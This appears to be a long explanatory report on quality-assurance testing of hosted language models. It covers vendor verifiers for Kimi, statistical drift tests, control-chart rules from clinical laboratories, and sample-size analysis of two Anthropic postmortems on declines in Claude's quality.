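A host must pass the whole parameter check before moving on to the other checks. The version in *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)*, part of the open-source evaluation toolkit EvalScope, needs at most 22 one-line requests for a given type of host, each asking the model to say "OK". The host should accept the default settings and reject the wrong ones. The requests cost almost nothing, but a host could pass even if its copy of the model had badly damaged weights.

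The mathematics test needs long answers because a small error in a host's cache or quantised weights may have no visible effect on a short answer but ruin a long one. The cache stores intermediate results for the text so far, so that the host doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. Moonshot allows up to 98,304 tokens per answer and averages 32 runs.

Moonshot's own service scored 98.4% on this test, 91.0% on OCRBench and 78.8% on MMMU Pro. The company published these scores as reference values but did not say how far below them a host may fall.

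### What a short daily version would lose

The full set of tests took Moonshot about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each, or roughly 240 processor-hours. Running it daily would occupy both servers for more than half of each day. On Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, one commenter objected that such a test would be hard to reproduce or scale. Another suggested running everything once and then rotating through the parts over two to four weeks. Under that schedule, a host that broke its image handling the day after the image tests could serve bad answers for most of a month before those tests ran again.

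The 15-hour version resembles method validation more than a suitability test. It makes sense before a host opens to customers and after each software update. Moonshot gives hosts early access to its models so they can test in advance, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* describes similar work with hosts before the company released K3's weights in July 2026. But customers usually don't know when a host has updated its software, so they would need a test they can run daily themselves.

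Suppose a customer sends the parameter probes and 100 randomly chosen tool-call prompts each morning. The standard error of F1 is under one percentage point with all 4,000 prompts, but about five points with 100, because only about 37 of those lead either copy to call a tool. A good K2-0905 host, with a true F1 of 84%, would fall below the 80% limit about one morning in five. Lowering the limit to 74% would reduce these false alarms to about one morning in forty, but a host at 69.5%, like Groq, would then pass about one morning in four.

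So the short version could detect the original vLLM fault on the first day and a moderate fault within a few days. It would miss most faults that appear only with image inputs or very long answers. The customer could add the five-minute OCRBench test to check image inputs, but there is no obvious way to shorten the test for long answers, because the model has to generate them.

### When the reference is wrong or changes

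The test itself caused part of vLLM's third fault. Some of the verifier's prompts contained old tool calls with malformed identifiers that Moonshot's own service had generated. That service renamed the identifiers before running the model, so they caused problems only for other hosts. Moonshot later corrected the prompts. A host can also score lower because it lacks the Enforcer, which is not in the published weights. Hosts have some reason to want a neutral reference, because Moonshot competes with them to sell access to Kimi and its newsletter promoted the official service's tool-calling performance alongside the results.

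The official service also changes. A faster version made 1,301 tool calls in the figures vLLM quotes and 1,398 in November 2025, a rise that is probably too large to be chance. Moonshot may have altered the service, or the corrected prompts may have caused the rise. According to TrustList's *Moonshot to retire its Kimi K2 API models*, Moonshot plans to withdraw K2 models from its own service at the end of December 2026. Other hosts can keep running the public weights, but they will have no live official service to compare with.

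One substitute is a stored set of answers, such as EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, which distributes 2,000 of the prompts with the official decisions attached. The stored decisions can't drift, but they come from a single run of a service that often gives different decisions when run again, and any mistakes in them remain.

Artificial Analysis takes another approach in an index it launched in August 2026. It runs the official weights on its own hardware at the precision the developer recommends, and publishes the full set-up so that others can rebuild the reference. This removes the competitor's influence, but not every error. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* records that the reference for one model, Meta's Muse Spark Open, itself needed a parser repair. The firm also had to correct the answers to two of the 25 questions in its long-document test.

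### Results from late 2026

Moonshot's tool-call figures are for models from 2025, and the company has since released K3 and, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, K3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) has newer results for K3. The index averages tests of tool calling, scientific reasoning and long documents, and gives each host's score as a percentage of the reference. Of 12 services offering K3, ten were in line with the reference and two fell below it. Across six models, 24 of 103 services fell below the reference. If all 103 had matched it, chance alone would have put about two or three below it.

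Quantisation, which customers often suspect, did little harm in some of these tests. All three services that ran GLM-5.3 Flash at a lower precision than the reference scored in line with it. Two others limited answers to about 32,000 tokens, so about half of their answers to the reasoning questions were cut off before the model reached a conclusion. They scored 22.3% and 28.5% on those questions, against 55.4% for the reference. Two services for Muse Spark Open sent booking numbers and similar text to tools in the wrong data type. They scored more than eight points below the reference on tool calling but within two points of it on the other tests, so they would have passed a check without tool calls.

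The index counts a service as in line with the reference if the 95% confidence interval around its score includes 100%. That interval extends about 4.3 points either way on average, so a service that scores 96% usually passes. This limit is odd because fewer repeats would widen the interval and make passing easier. Chemists instead tighten the limit when they make fewer injections. A stricter rule would require the whole interval to lie above some minimum, say 95%, so that a host could not benefit from a noisy test. The results were collected between 8 October and 4 November, and a host may have changed its software since then.

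### Published prompts

Half of the original verifier's prompts are public, so a host could tune its software to do well on them. Moonshot could detect this by comparing scores on the public and private halves, because a tuned host should do better on the public half. A host can also easily improve its schema accuracy without cheating. Moonshot recommends that hosts force every tool call into the right form, which prevents malformed calls but doesn't make the model search for the right thing.

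A Hacker News commenter pointed out that a dishonest host could run the proper model only when it recognises the test, and compared this to Volkswagen's emissions scandal. Others replied that the check is meant to catch accidents, and that a host who cheated this way would be committing deliberate fraud rather than quietly cutting costs. The vLLM case supports the first point, since nobody there was trying to deceive anyone. A customer who suspects fraud needs control prompts that look like ordinary traffic.

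### Agreement and correctness

F1 counts every decision by the reference as correct. If Moonshot's service answers a question about today's weather from memory, a host whose copy sensibly looks it up loses precision. F1 also depends only on whether the model called any tool. If a user asks for a flight on 12 May and the copy requests one for 12 June, the request passes both measures, because the reference also called a tool and the date is in the correct format. Statistical tests that compare the whole distribution of outputs use more of the response, but they too measure how closely a host matches the reference.

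Artificial Analysis scores its tests against known answers, which helps to identify the better of two copies when they disagree. A host whose copy of GLM-5.3 Flash matched the reference exactly would still answer 44.6% of the reasoning questions wrongly. A customer can use these checks to decide whether a host's copy still behaves like the one in the validation study. The customer needs other evidence to judge whether that model was good enough for their purpose, and whether it still is after the questions or the right answers have changed.

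## Statistical tests for unannounced changes to a hosted model

Moonshot's customers can compare a host with the official service, but customers of a closed model often have only the same service's earlier answers for comparison. When the answers differ, they have to decide whether the model has changed or the difference is only the usual randomness in its output. Cheap statistical tests can now distinguish the two, but the first well-known attempt went wrong because of the questions it used.

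### The prime-number test

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. One task was to say whether a number such as 17,077 is prime. On 500 such questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become much less capable.

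Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime, and they tested the same models on 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime, and the June version called almost every number composite. On a test made only of primes, a model that always answers "prime" scores 100% and one that always answers "composite" scores zero, although neither can tell primes from composites.

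Chen and colleagues revised the study in August 2023 and added composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy on the mixed set fell from 84% to 51%, about what a model would score by nearly always answering "composite". The March version did better than guessing. If half the numbers were composite and it got 97.6% of the primes right, it must have got about 70% of the composites right. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded composites with a factor below 30, which removed all the easy ones and may explain why they saw so little ability. GPT-4 probably got worse at this task, but by much less than first reported.

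The study's programming test had a similar problem. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% for the March version to 10% for the June version, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around the code. Without these marks, the June version did better than the March one, at about 70% against 50%. The change would still have broken any software that ran the code directly, so a customer should record format and correctness separately.

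A set of controls therefore needs questions for each possible correct answer, much as a chemist injects a blank to check that the instrument doesn't detect the drug when it is absent. In a later talk, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) also warned that a result may depend on the wording of the prompt, and that the test questions may have been in a model's training data. Using several wordings and some unpublished questions would reduce both problems.

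### Model equality testing

Two versions of a model can have the same accuracy and still behave differently, for example by making different mistakes. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) therefore tests whether two sets of outputs come from the same probability distribution, without scoring whether the answers are correct. Statisticians call this a two-sample problem. One sample comes from the reference, which can be the published weights or the same service at an earlier date, and the other comes from the service today.

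The difficulty is that a model can continue a paragraph in an enormous number of ways, so even two runs of the same model rarely produce identical text. Gao and colleagues count partial matches instead. They line up two answers to the same prompt and take the share of positions at which both have the same token. This similarity measure is a string kernel, a function that scores how alike two texts are. The test then combines three averages into the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

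MMD = S_reference + S_service − 2 × S_between

S_reference is the average similarity between two reference answers, S_service is the average between two answers from the service, and S_between is the average when one answer comes from each. If the distributions are the same, all three averages should be about equal and the MMD should be near zero. If the averages are 0.10, 0.13 and 0.10, respectively, the MMD is 0.03 because the service's answers resemble one another more than they resemble the reference answers.

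Gao and colleagues found this pattern at Perplexity, one of the companies then hosting Meta's Llama models. Perplexity's copy of Llama-3 8B gave the same publisher and year all three times it was asked to continue a text about a book of interviews, while the original weights gave three different continuations.

To find out whether 0.03 could be due to chance, the tester can pool all the answers, divide them at random into two groups and recalculate the MMD. After a thousand repeats, the p-value is the share of random divisions with an MMD at least as large as the original. If four of the thousand divisions reach 0.03, the p-value is 0.004 and chance is an unlikely explanation.

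The power of a test is its probability of detecting a difference that exists. Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts with an average of ten answers each, or 250 from each of the two sources being compared. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the median power was 77.4% against quantised models and models with a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that identifies the text as machine-made), so a single run would miss a typical change of this kind almost a quarter of the time. Power was much lower for distinguishing 32-bit from 16-bit arithmetic. The test always detected the substitution of an entirely different model, except within the Llama family, where its power against some substitutions was about 75%.

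"Model Equality Testing" (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) reports tests of 31 endpoints, each one model at one host, in summer 2024. The endpoints covered four Llama models and nine companies, and each test cost less than a dollar. Many hosts reasonably use 16-bit arithmetic, so an endpoint failed only if its outputs differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit weights. Eleven endpoints failed, including all four of Perplexity's. Fireworks' and Groq's copies of Llama-3.1 8B passed on Wikipedia text but failed on programming questions, so customers should choose prompts that resemble their own work. All of Together's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together and that the results were withheld from every host until publication.

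### Testing every hour

Even a small cost per test adds up when the test runs every hour. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) estimate that hourly model equality testing of a single endpoint would cost $146 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $0.14 for their own method.

This test uses the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, which some services return along with the text and which contain far more information than the chosen token alone. The tester sends the letter "x", asks for one token and records the log probabilities. These vary slightly between requests, partly because the server processes different customers' requests in the same batch, and the makeup of the batch affects the arithmetic. The tester therefore repeats the request, averages the log probability of each token, and takes the mean absolute difference between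 the old and new averages. Randomly regrouping the old and new measurements then gives a p-value, as before.

To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues altered five small open models in 290 ways, for example by training them a little further or deleting some of their weights. They report the probability that a test gives a changed model a higher reading than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, a set of 100 algebra questions 0.878, and model equality testing 0.670. Model equality testing reliably detected deletions only when they removed half of the weights, while log-probability tracking reliably detected deletions of about a thousandth.

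Limited access is the main obstacle. In one study, only 23% of the endpoints available through OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, returned log probabilities. The researchers monitored 189 endpoints for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. When they asked four of the companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, so nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 37 were real.

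A second method from the same group needs only text. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most probable first token. At temperature zero the model should always pick the top token, but when two are nearly tied, tiny variations in the arithmetic make it pick sometimes one and sometimes the other. Even a slight change to the weights usually breaks the tie, after which only one of the tokens appears.

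The tester finds border inputs by sending many very short prompts three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer. To build the reference, the tester sends five of these prompts 50 times each. Each later check needs only three answers per prompt. If two tokens are equally likely, three answers will all be the same a quarter of the time by chance, so identical answers to one prompt are weak evidence of a change. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is about one in a thousand.

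Hourly checks with this method cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, and it scored 0.90 on a similar set of altered models. Searches found border inputs on 73% to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how thorough they were. In a separate trial, daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days detected eight lasting changes. The host's public changelog confirmed that one of these occurred when Together redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger model.

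Some customers buy access through a reseller and want to know whether they are getting the advertised model. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) test this in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* by asking five simple multiple-choice questions, such as which colour or number to pick, 50 times each. Models have strong and differing preferences in these choices. Suppose the official service picked blue 600 times and red 400 times, while the reseller's copy picked blue 20 times and red 30 times. A chi-squared test, which compares observed counts with those expected if both had the same preferences, gives a p-value of 0.005. The method then combines the p-values from the five questions, giving most weight to the smallest. If the other four were all 0.5, the combined value would be 0.025, still below the usual limit of 0.05.

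The test nearly always detected when one of 16 current models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, was substituted for another. The 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models that Miao and colleagues priced, so testing every hour would cost $26 to $420 a year. They didn't check whether the test detects quantised copies of the right model.

| Test | Access needed | Cost of hourly tests for a year | Changes it can detect |
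|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Text | $146 | Many cases of quantisation; most substitutions |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | $0.14 | A single step of further training |
| Border inputs | Text at temperature zero, from a model with near ties | $2.20 | Usually a single step of further training |
| Multiple-choice preferences | Text, and a trusted copy of the advertised model | $26–420 | Substitution of another model |

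### Control charts and false alarms

Anyone who tests often enough will get false alarms. An hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate raises about 438 a year on an unchanged model. Hospital laboratories check their analysers with control samples every day and have dealt with this problem for decades.

Laboratories plot each control result on a control chart, which has a line at the control's mean and further lines one, two and three standard deviations (SD) on either side, all calculated from a period when the system was working properly. If results follow a normal distribution, 95.45% of them fall within 2 SD of the mean. Suppose a laboratory runs ten independent controls a day and treats any result outside 2 SD as an alarm. The chance that all ten pass is 0.9545 to the tenth power, or 63%, so the laboratory gets a false alarm on about 37% of days. Staff who have to investigate false alarms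 two or three times a week will soon stop taking alarms seriously.

Limits of 3 SD reduce the false alarms to under 3% of days, but moderate faults can then go unnoticed for some time. Westgard, in *"Westgard Rules" and Multirules*, describes a compromise that many laboratories use. A result beyond 2 SD is only a warning to look more closely. The laboratory rejects the run if it finds any of these patterns:

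- one result beyond 3 SD;
- two consecutive results beyond 2 SD on the same side of the mean;
- one result above +2 SD and another below −2 SD in the same run;
- four consecutive results beyond 1 SD on the same side;
- ten consecutive results on the same side of the mean.

These patterns are rare in a working system. For example, the chance that two given results both fall beyond 2 SD on the same side is about 0.1%. A lasting shift makes several of these patterns much more likely. The next table is based on one control result a day, with results that are independent and normally distributed, and a fault that shifts their mean by 2 SD.

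| Rule | False alarm within four days | Fault detected within four days |
|---|---|---|
| Any result beyond 2 SD | 17% | 94% |
| Any result beyond 3 SD | 1.1% | 50% |
| Beyond 3 SD, or two in a row beyond 2 SD, or four in a row beyond 1 SD | 1.5% | 79% |

The combined rules detect far more faults than the 3 SD limit, with very few extra false alarms. The advantage isn't always this large. Moore, Walker and Rudolf (2023) simulated Westgard's rules and a simple chart, and found that the rules did better only over a narrow range of the trade-off between false alarms and missed faults.

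Applying the rules to ten control prompts also needs some care. In Westgard's *QC – The Chances of Rejection*, the largest practical schemes have six control measurements and falsely reject 6% to 8% of good runs. Westgard QC's *Abuses, Misuses, and In-excuses* advises laboratories to calculate or simulate the error rates of any new combination of rules before using it. An AI operator has more reason to do this, because many control prompts are scored only right or wrong, so their results don't follow a normal distribution. Ten prompts sent to the same server in the same minute may also not be independent. The operator could estimate the false alarm rate by replaying the rules on a few months of stored results from a stable period and counting the alarms.

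### Testing after every result

Some operators repeat the test after every new result without correcting for how often they look. *Who Drifted* (2026) tests this practice on a model that grades other models' answers. Although nothing had changed, a standard test at the 5% level eventually raised an alarm in 75% of the runs on one dataset and 67% on another. Chauvin and colleagues avoided the problem by raising an alarm only when a reading was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, but they chose that limit without confirmed changes to check it against.

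A more principled solution is the e-value, a running score of the evidence that the model has changed. Suppose a control prompt normally passes 90% of the time, and the operator wants to detect a fall to 70%. The score starts at 1. Each pass multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, and each failure multiplies it by 0.3/0.1, or 3. If the pass rate is still 90%, the average multiplier is 1, so the score does not tend to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20, however often the operator checks it. If the operator sets the alarm threshold at 20, three failures at the start trigger the alarm by bringing the score to 27.

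The disadvantage is that a long period with few failures lowers the score. After 18 passes and two failures it is about 0.1, and it would then take five failures in a row to reach 20. Restarting the score helps, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) applies e-values to hosted models, using numerical summaries of their answers to ordinary prompts. Every method of this kind needs an alarm threshold, and *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the resulting trade-off between false alarms and delay in detecting a change.

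### Harmless changes and unsuitable inputs

Even a true alarm may not matter to the customer. In one of the 37 changes found by log-probability tracking, the probabilities stayed the same, so the host had probably made only a superficial change in how it turned tokens into text. The MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences among the endpoints that Gao and colleagues tested on programming questions. The multiple-choice test also reacts to settings. When Miao and colleagues kept the same model, DeepSeek Flash, but added a modest instruction, such as to answer in lower case, at least 99% of the tests raised an alarm, yet some larger changes to the model's settings never raised one.

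One way to avoid false alarms is to choose signals that harmless changes rarely affect. *KBF* (2026) compares answers to questions near the limits of a model's knowledge, with randomness turned off, because changes in how a host runs the model seldom alter these answers. However, a test designed to be insensitive to small changes may also miss a small fault. A customer could instead use a quick, sensitive test like Westgard's 2 SD line, as a warning that prompts a slower test on questions from the customer's own work with known answers. The slower test needs many more questions if the suspected loss of quality is small.

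None of these tests examines the customer's own inputs, so none can detect an input shift. If an insurer validates a model on motor claims and then starts sending it flood claims, the tests still pass, even if the model misreads half of the new claims.

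## Two declines in Claude's quality that internal tests missed

Customers who test a hosted model see only its outputs. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, can also inspect the weights, the servers and the code. Even so, its evaluations twice failed to show a decline that users had noticed, first in August and September 2025 and again in March and April 2026.

Anthropic published an account of each incident. The two accounts describe six faults, three in the servers and three in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Nobody outside the company can check the causes it gives, but the accounts are detailed enough to work out which control prompts would have exposed each fault, and how many prompts it would have taken.

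### Three server faults in 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of processor, including Google's TPUs. It sells access directly and through two cloud platforms, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) traces the first decline to three faults that overlapped in late August.

On 5 August the service began sending some Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, which Anthropic had set up for a coming version that could take in a million tokens at once. The misrouted requests got worse answers. At first, this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change in how the company spread traffic between servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong server. Anthropic corrected the routing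 on 4 September and finished installing the fix on 18 September.

Any short prompt sent through the public service could have been affected by this fault, so the control prompts could have been ordinary ones, but the operator would have needed to send many of them. Anthropic, unlike its customers, could also have taken the simpler step of recording which servers handled each control prompt and checking that they were the right ones.

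The second fault, a wrong setting on the TPU servers, began on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should almost never appear, so an answer in English might contain a Thai or Chinese word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

An operator could catch this fault by asking for a long answer in plain English and having software search it for characters from other alphabets. The search needs no reference answer, so it could also run on answers to real users. It has to run often. Willison noted an earlier Anthropic report of a serving fault, probably this one, that affected both Opus models for 56.5 hours. A weekly check would have had only a one-in-three chance of falling within that time.

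### The token that disappeared

The third 2025 fault was in the step that picks each token. Before picking, Claude's software ranks the possible tokens by probability and keeps only the top ones, until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. Ranking is slow because a large model runs on many chips, so on TPUs Anthropic used a faster approximate method. Any errors should have involved only the least likely tokens, but because of a bug in the compiler (the program that translates code into instructions for the chip), the method sometimes dropped the most likely token.

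Engineers had seen something similar in December 2024 and added a workaround. They later found that the model calculated probabilities with 16 bits but the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits, so two steps could produce different results for which token was most likely. In late August 2025 they fixed this mismatch with new code and removed the workaround, which they considered no longer necessary but which had also been hiding the compiler bug.

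Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company's public incident log, dates the resulting fault in Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 from 26 August to 5 September. Engineers could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. The fault lasted until 12 September in Opus 3, when engineers recognised the symptoms in users' complaints.

A good control prompt for this fault, such as a request to copy out a long list of random words, makes the next token almost certain at every step. If the correct token has a probability of 0.995 and the threshold is 0.99, working software keeps only that token, so even one different token shows that something is wrong. A list of a thousand words tests for the fault at least a thousand times.

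Even this prompt could fail to reveal the bug on a test server. The bug appeared only when the server processed certain numbers of requests together, and only with some model configurations. Switching on debugging tools could make it appear or disappear, and the same prompt might work once and fail the next time. The operator would therefore have to send the prompt to the servers that customers use, under normal load and at different times of day.

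### Why the evaluations stayed normal

Before releasing a change, Anthropic relied mainly on benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, along with spot checks and a trial on a small group. McAllister says the benchmarks missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. If a stray token breaks a program, an agent may notice the error message and fix the program. The benchmark then records a success, although a user would have noticed the strange mistake and the extra steps taken to fix it.

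Complaints increased but were hard to interpret. Each fault affected different models on different platforms, so some users had serious trouble while others saw nothing wrong. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the jump with that day's traffic change.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests (small automatic tests of individual pieces of code). The published test for the compiler bug only printed its outputs, so someone had to read them to see whether they were right. Hearn has a point, since testing the ranking step alone takes much less computation than running a benchmark and gives Claude no chance to recover from an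 error. But the bug was so erratic that a unit test could easily have passed too.

### How many prompts it takes to meet a rare fault

Suppose a fault affects a share p of requests and each control prompt has the same independent chance of meeting it. All n prompts miss the fault with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of meeting it at least once, the operator needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

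This gives 373 prompts at a rate of 0.8% and 18 at 16%. The routing fault was much rarer on the cloud platforms. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock, which would have required about 1,660 prompts. It stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI, so an operator there would have needed 750,000 or more.

These figures assume independent prompts, but the routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, its follow-ups were likely to go there too. If the operator sends all 373 prompts in ten long conversations, and each conversation stays on one server, there are only ten chances to meet the fault. The probability of meeting it drops from 95% to about 8%. Each control prompt should therefore start a new conversation. Using several accounts and locations probably also helps, since a customer doesn't know how the service chooses a server.

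The operator also has to recognise the fault when it appears. A Thai word in the middle of an English answer is easy to spot, but a slightly worse answer is weak evidence of a fault. Suppose the right servers answer a control question correctly 95% of the time and the wrong servers 75%. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, overall accuracy falls from 95% to 94.84%. The operator would need nearly 300,000 prompts in each period to detect that drop reliably by comparing accuracy before and after the misrouting began. If 16% are misrouted, accuracy falls to 91.8%, and about 940 prompts in each period are enough.

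In the first three weeks of the routing fault, a benchmark that reported only average accuracy had almost no chance of detecting it. An operator is much more likely to detect such a fault by looking for specific symptoms that a working system almost never produces.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

The 2026 faults were in the software between the user and the model. Claude Code gives the model standing instructions, stores the conversation history and sets how much the model reasons before it acts. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, describes three harmful changes to this software. The changes also affected two related products. The API, through which customers' own programs reach the model, was unaffected, so control prompts sent through it would have passed the whole time.

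**Reasoning effort.** On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 from high to medium, because at high effort Claude occasionally reasoned for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but much shorter waits. The company considered this a good tradeoff, but users disagreed. Anthropic used notices in the program to tell them about the change and made the setting easier to find, but most left it at medium, and on 7 April the company restored the higher default.

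A control prompt sent through Claude Code with default settings could have exposed this change on the first day, if the operator had recorded how long Claude reasoned as well as whether the answer was right. But Anthropic already knew about the decline and had misjudged how much of it users would accept. More testing of the same kind would not have helped much, because the company needed a better acceptance limit.

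**Deleted reasoning.** Claude Code normally keeps Claude's earlier reasoning in the session history so that Claude can see why it made an edit. To save users money, the service also caches recently processed text, but it clears the cache after a period of inactivity. If someone returned to a session after more than an hour, the service had to process the whole history again. On 26 March Anthropic introduced a change meant to delete the old reasoning once at that point, to shorten the history.

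A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so Claude kept only its most recent block of reasoning and worked increasingly without a record of why it had done things. Users saw it forget, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Because the history kept changing, later requests also missed the cache, and Anthropic thinks this is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast.

The change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, tests of the whole program and everyday use by staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public build. The engineers needed more than a week to find the cause, and released the fix on 10 April.

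No single-question control could have revealed this bug. The operator would have had to give Claude a long programming task, leave the session idle for over an hour, and then continue for several turns. The test has to check what Claude remembers from after the break, because Anthropic meant to delete the reasoning from before it. Recording how much of each request came from the cache would be simpler. In a working product, only the first request after the break should miss the cache, but with the bug the later ones miss it too. Such a test takes more than an hour but needs little computing, so an operator could run it every day. It should cover each version of the product, because most command-line sessions would have passed during the display experiment.

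**Length limits.** On 16 April Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length. To shorten its output, the company added standing instructions to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. After users complained, the company tested a broader set of tasks, removing one line of the instructions at a time. On one evaluation, both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did 3% worse with the limits in place. Anthropic removed them on 20 April.

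An operator who counted the words in each answer would have noticed this change immediately. But the count doesn't show whether the shorter answers were worse, and finding the 3% drop takes far more work.

### How many tasks it takes to detect a small decline

Suppose an agent normally completes 70% of its tasks and a fault reduces this to 67%. The operator wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall, using a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate. The number of tasks needed before the change, and again after it, is roughly

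n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With 0.70 and 0.67 the answer is about 3,750 tasks per group. The difference is squared, so a fall of only 1.5 points would require about 15,000.

Independent trackers use far smaller samples. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes one that gives Claude Code 50 tasks a day from SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark of software repairs. According to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, Marginlab built it because of the 2025 incident, and it always uses the latest public release. This avoids the difference between Anthropic's internal build and the public one. However, a result has to change by about 14 percentage points to stand out in one day, and by about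 5 in a week. The length limits were in force for only four days, or about 200 tasks, so a three-point drop would have been too small to detect. The tracker also gives Claude separate tasks, with no hour-long break, so it was unlikely to detect the deleted reasoning.

In an earlier discussion on frontpage, a site that copies threads from Hacker News, a co-author of the original SWE-bench objected to running 50 tasks once a day. He would run 300 tasks five or ten times a day. Marginlab's developer said its 50 daily tasks cost $100 to $150 at API prices, or $2 to $3 each. At that rate, ten runs of 300 tasks would cost $6,000 to $9,000 a day, which is a lot for an outsider to pay to check someone else's product.

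Using the same tasks before and after the change can reduce the number. Much of the variation in a benchmark score comes from the choice of tasks, because some are easy and others nearly impossible. In a paired comparison, tasks that Claude completes both times or fails both times cancel out, and only those with a changed result count. Let b be the share of tasks that succeed before and fail after, and c the share that do the reverse. The number of pairs is then

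n = [1.96 × √(b + c) + 0.84 × √(b + c − (b − c)²)]² / (b − c)²

If 6.5% of the tasks go from success to failure and 3.5% go the other way, the net fall is still three points, but about 870 pairs are enough. If 11.5% get worse and 8.5% get better, the net fall is the same, but the operator needs about 1,740 pairs.

A paired comparison therefore needs fewer tasks when the agent performs more consistently on each one. If its two results on the same task were no more alike than results on different tasks, they would differ in about 43% of pairs, and the number of tasks needed would return to about 3,750. Language models can be quite inconsistent, as Moonshot found when repeated runs of its own service differed in their tool calls. Repeating each task averages out some of this, which is a good argument for the ten daily runs. But running the same 300 tasks ten times can only show a decline on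 those tasks.

An operator that saved the result for each task doesn't need access to the old version. A customer who kept only last month's average can't pair the old and new results by task, and so has to run the larger test.

### The gap between the tested build and the public build

After the 2025 incident, Anthropic developed evaluations that distinguish working from broken software more reliably, and promised to run quality checks continuously on the servers that customers use. It added a search for unexpected characters to its release process and replaced the approximate ranking with an exact one, which is slightly slower. It also promised better tools for investigating complaints without weakening users' privacy.

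The 2026 incident partly tested these remedies. Anthropic reports that it could immediately confirm that the API and the servers were unaffected, which is at least consistent with better monitoring there. But the new faults were in Claude Code, where server checks could not reveal them, and the company again depended on users to find the problem. It credits people who sent feedback or posted examples that others could reproduce. By then, the first harmful change had been in place for more than a month.

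Anthropic's second set of remedies also covers the product. The company plans to have more staff use the exact public build. It also plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, and to test what each line does. Changes that might make Claude less capable will reach users gradually, after a waiting period. Anthropic is also giving its automated code reviewer more of the surrounding code. When it tried this on the faulty change to the history, Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

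These measures fit the faults well. Staff who use the public build are more likely to run into its bugs, and a gradual release leaves an unchanged group for comparison. The measures may still miss an unusual case like the hour-long break unless somebody writes a test for it.

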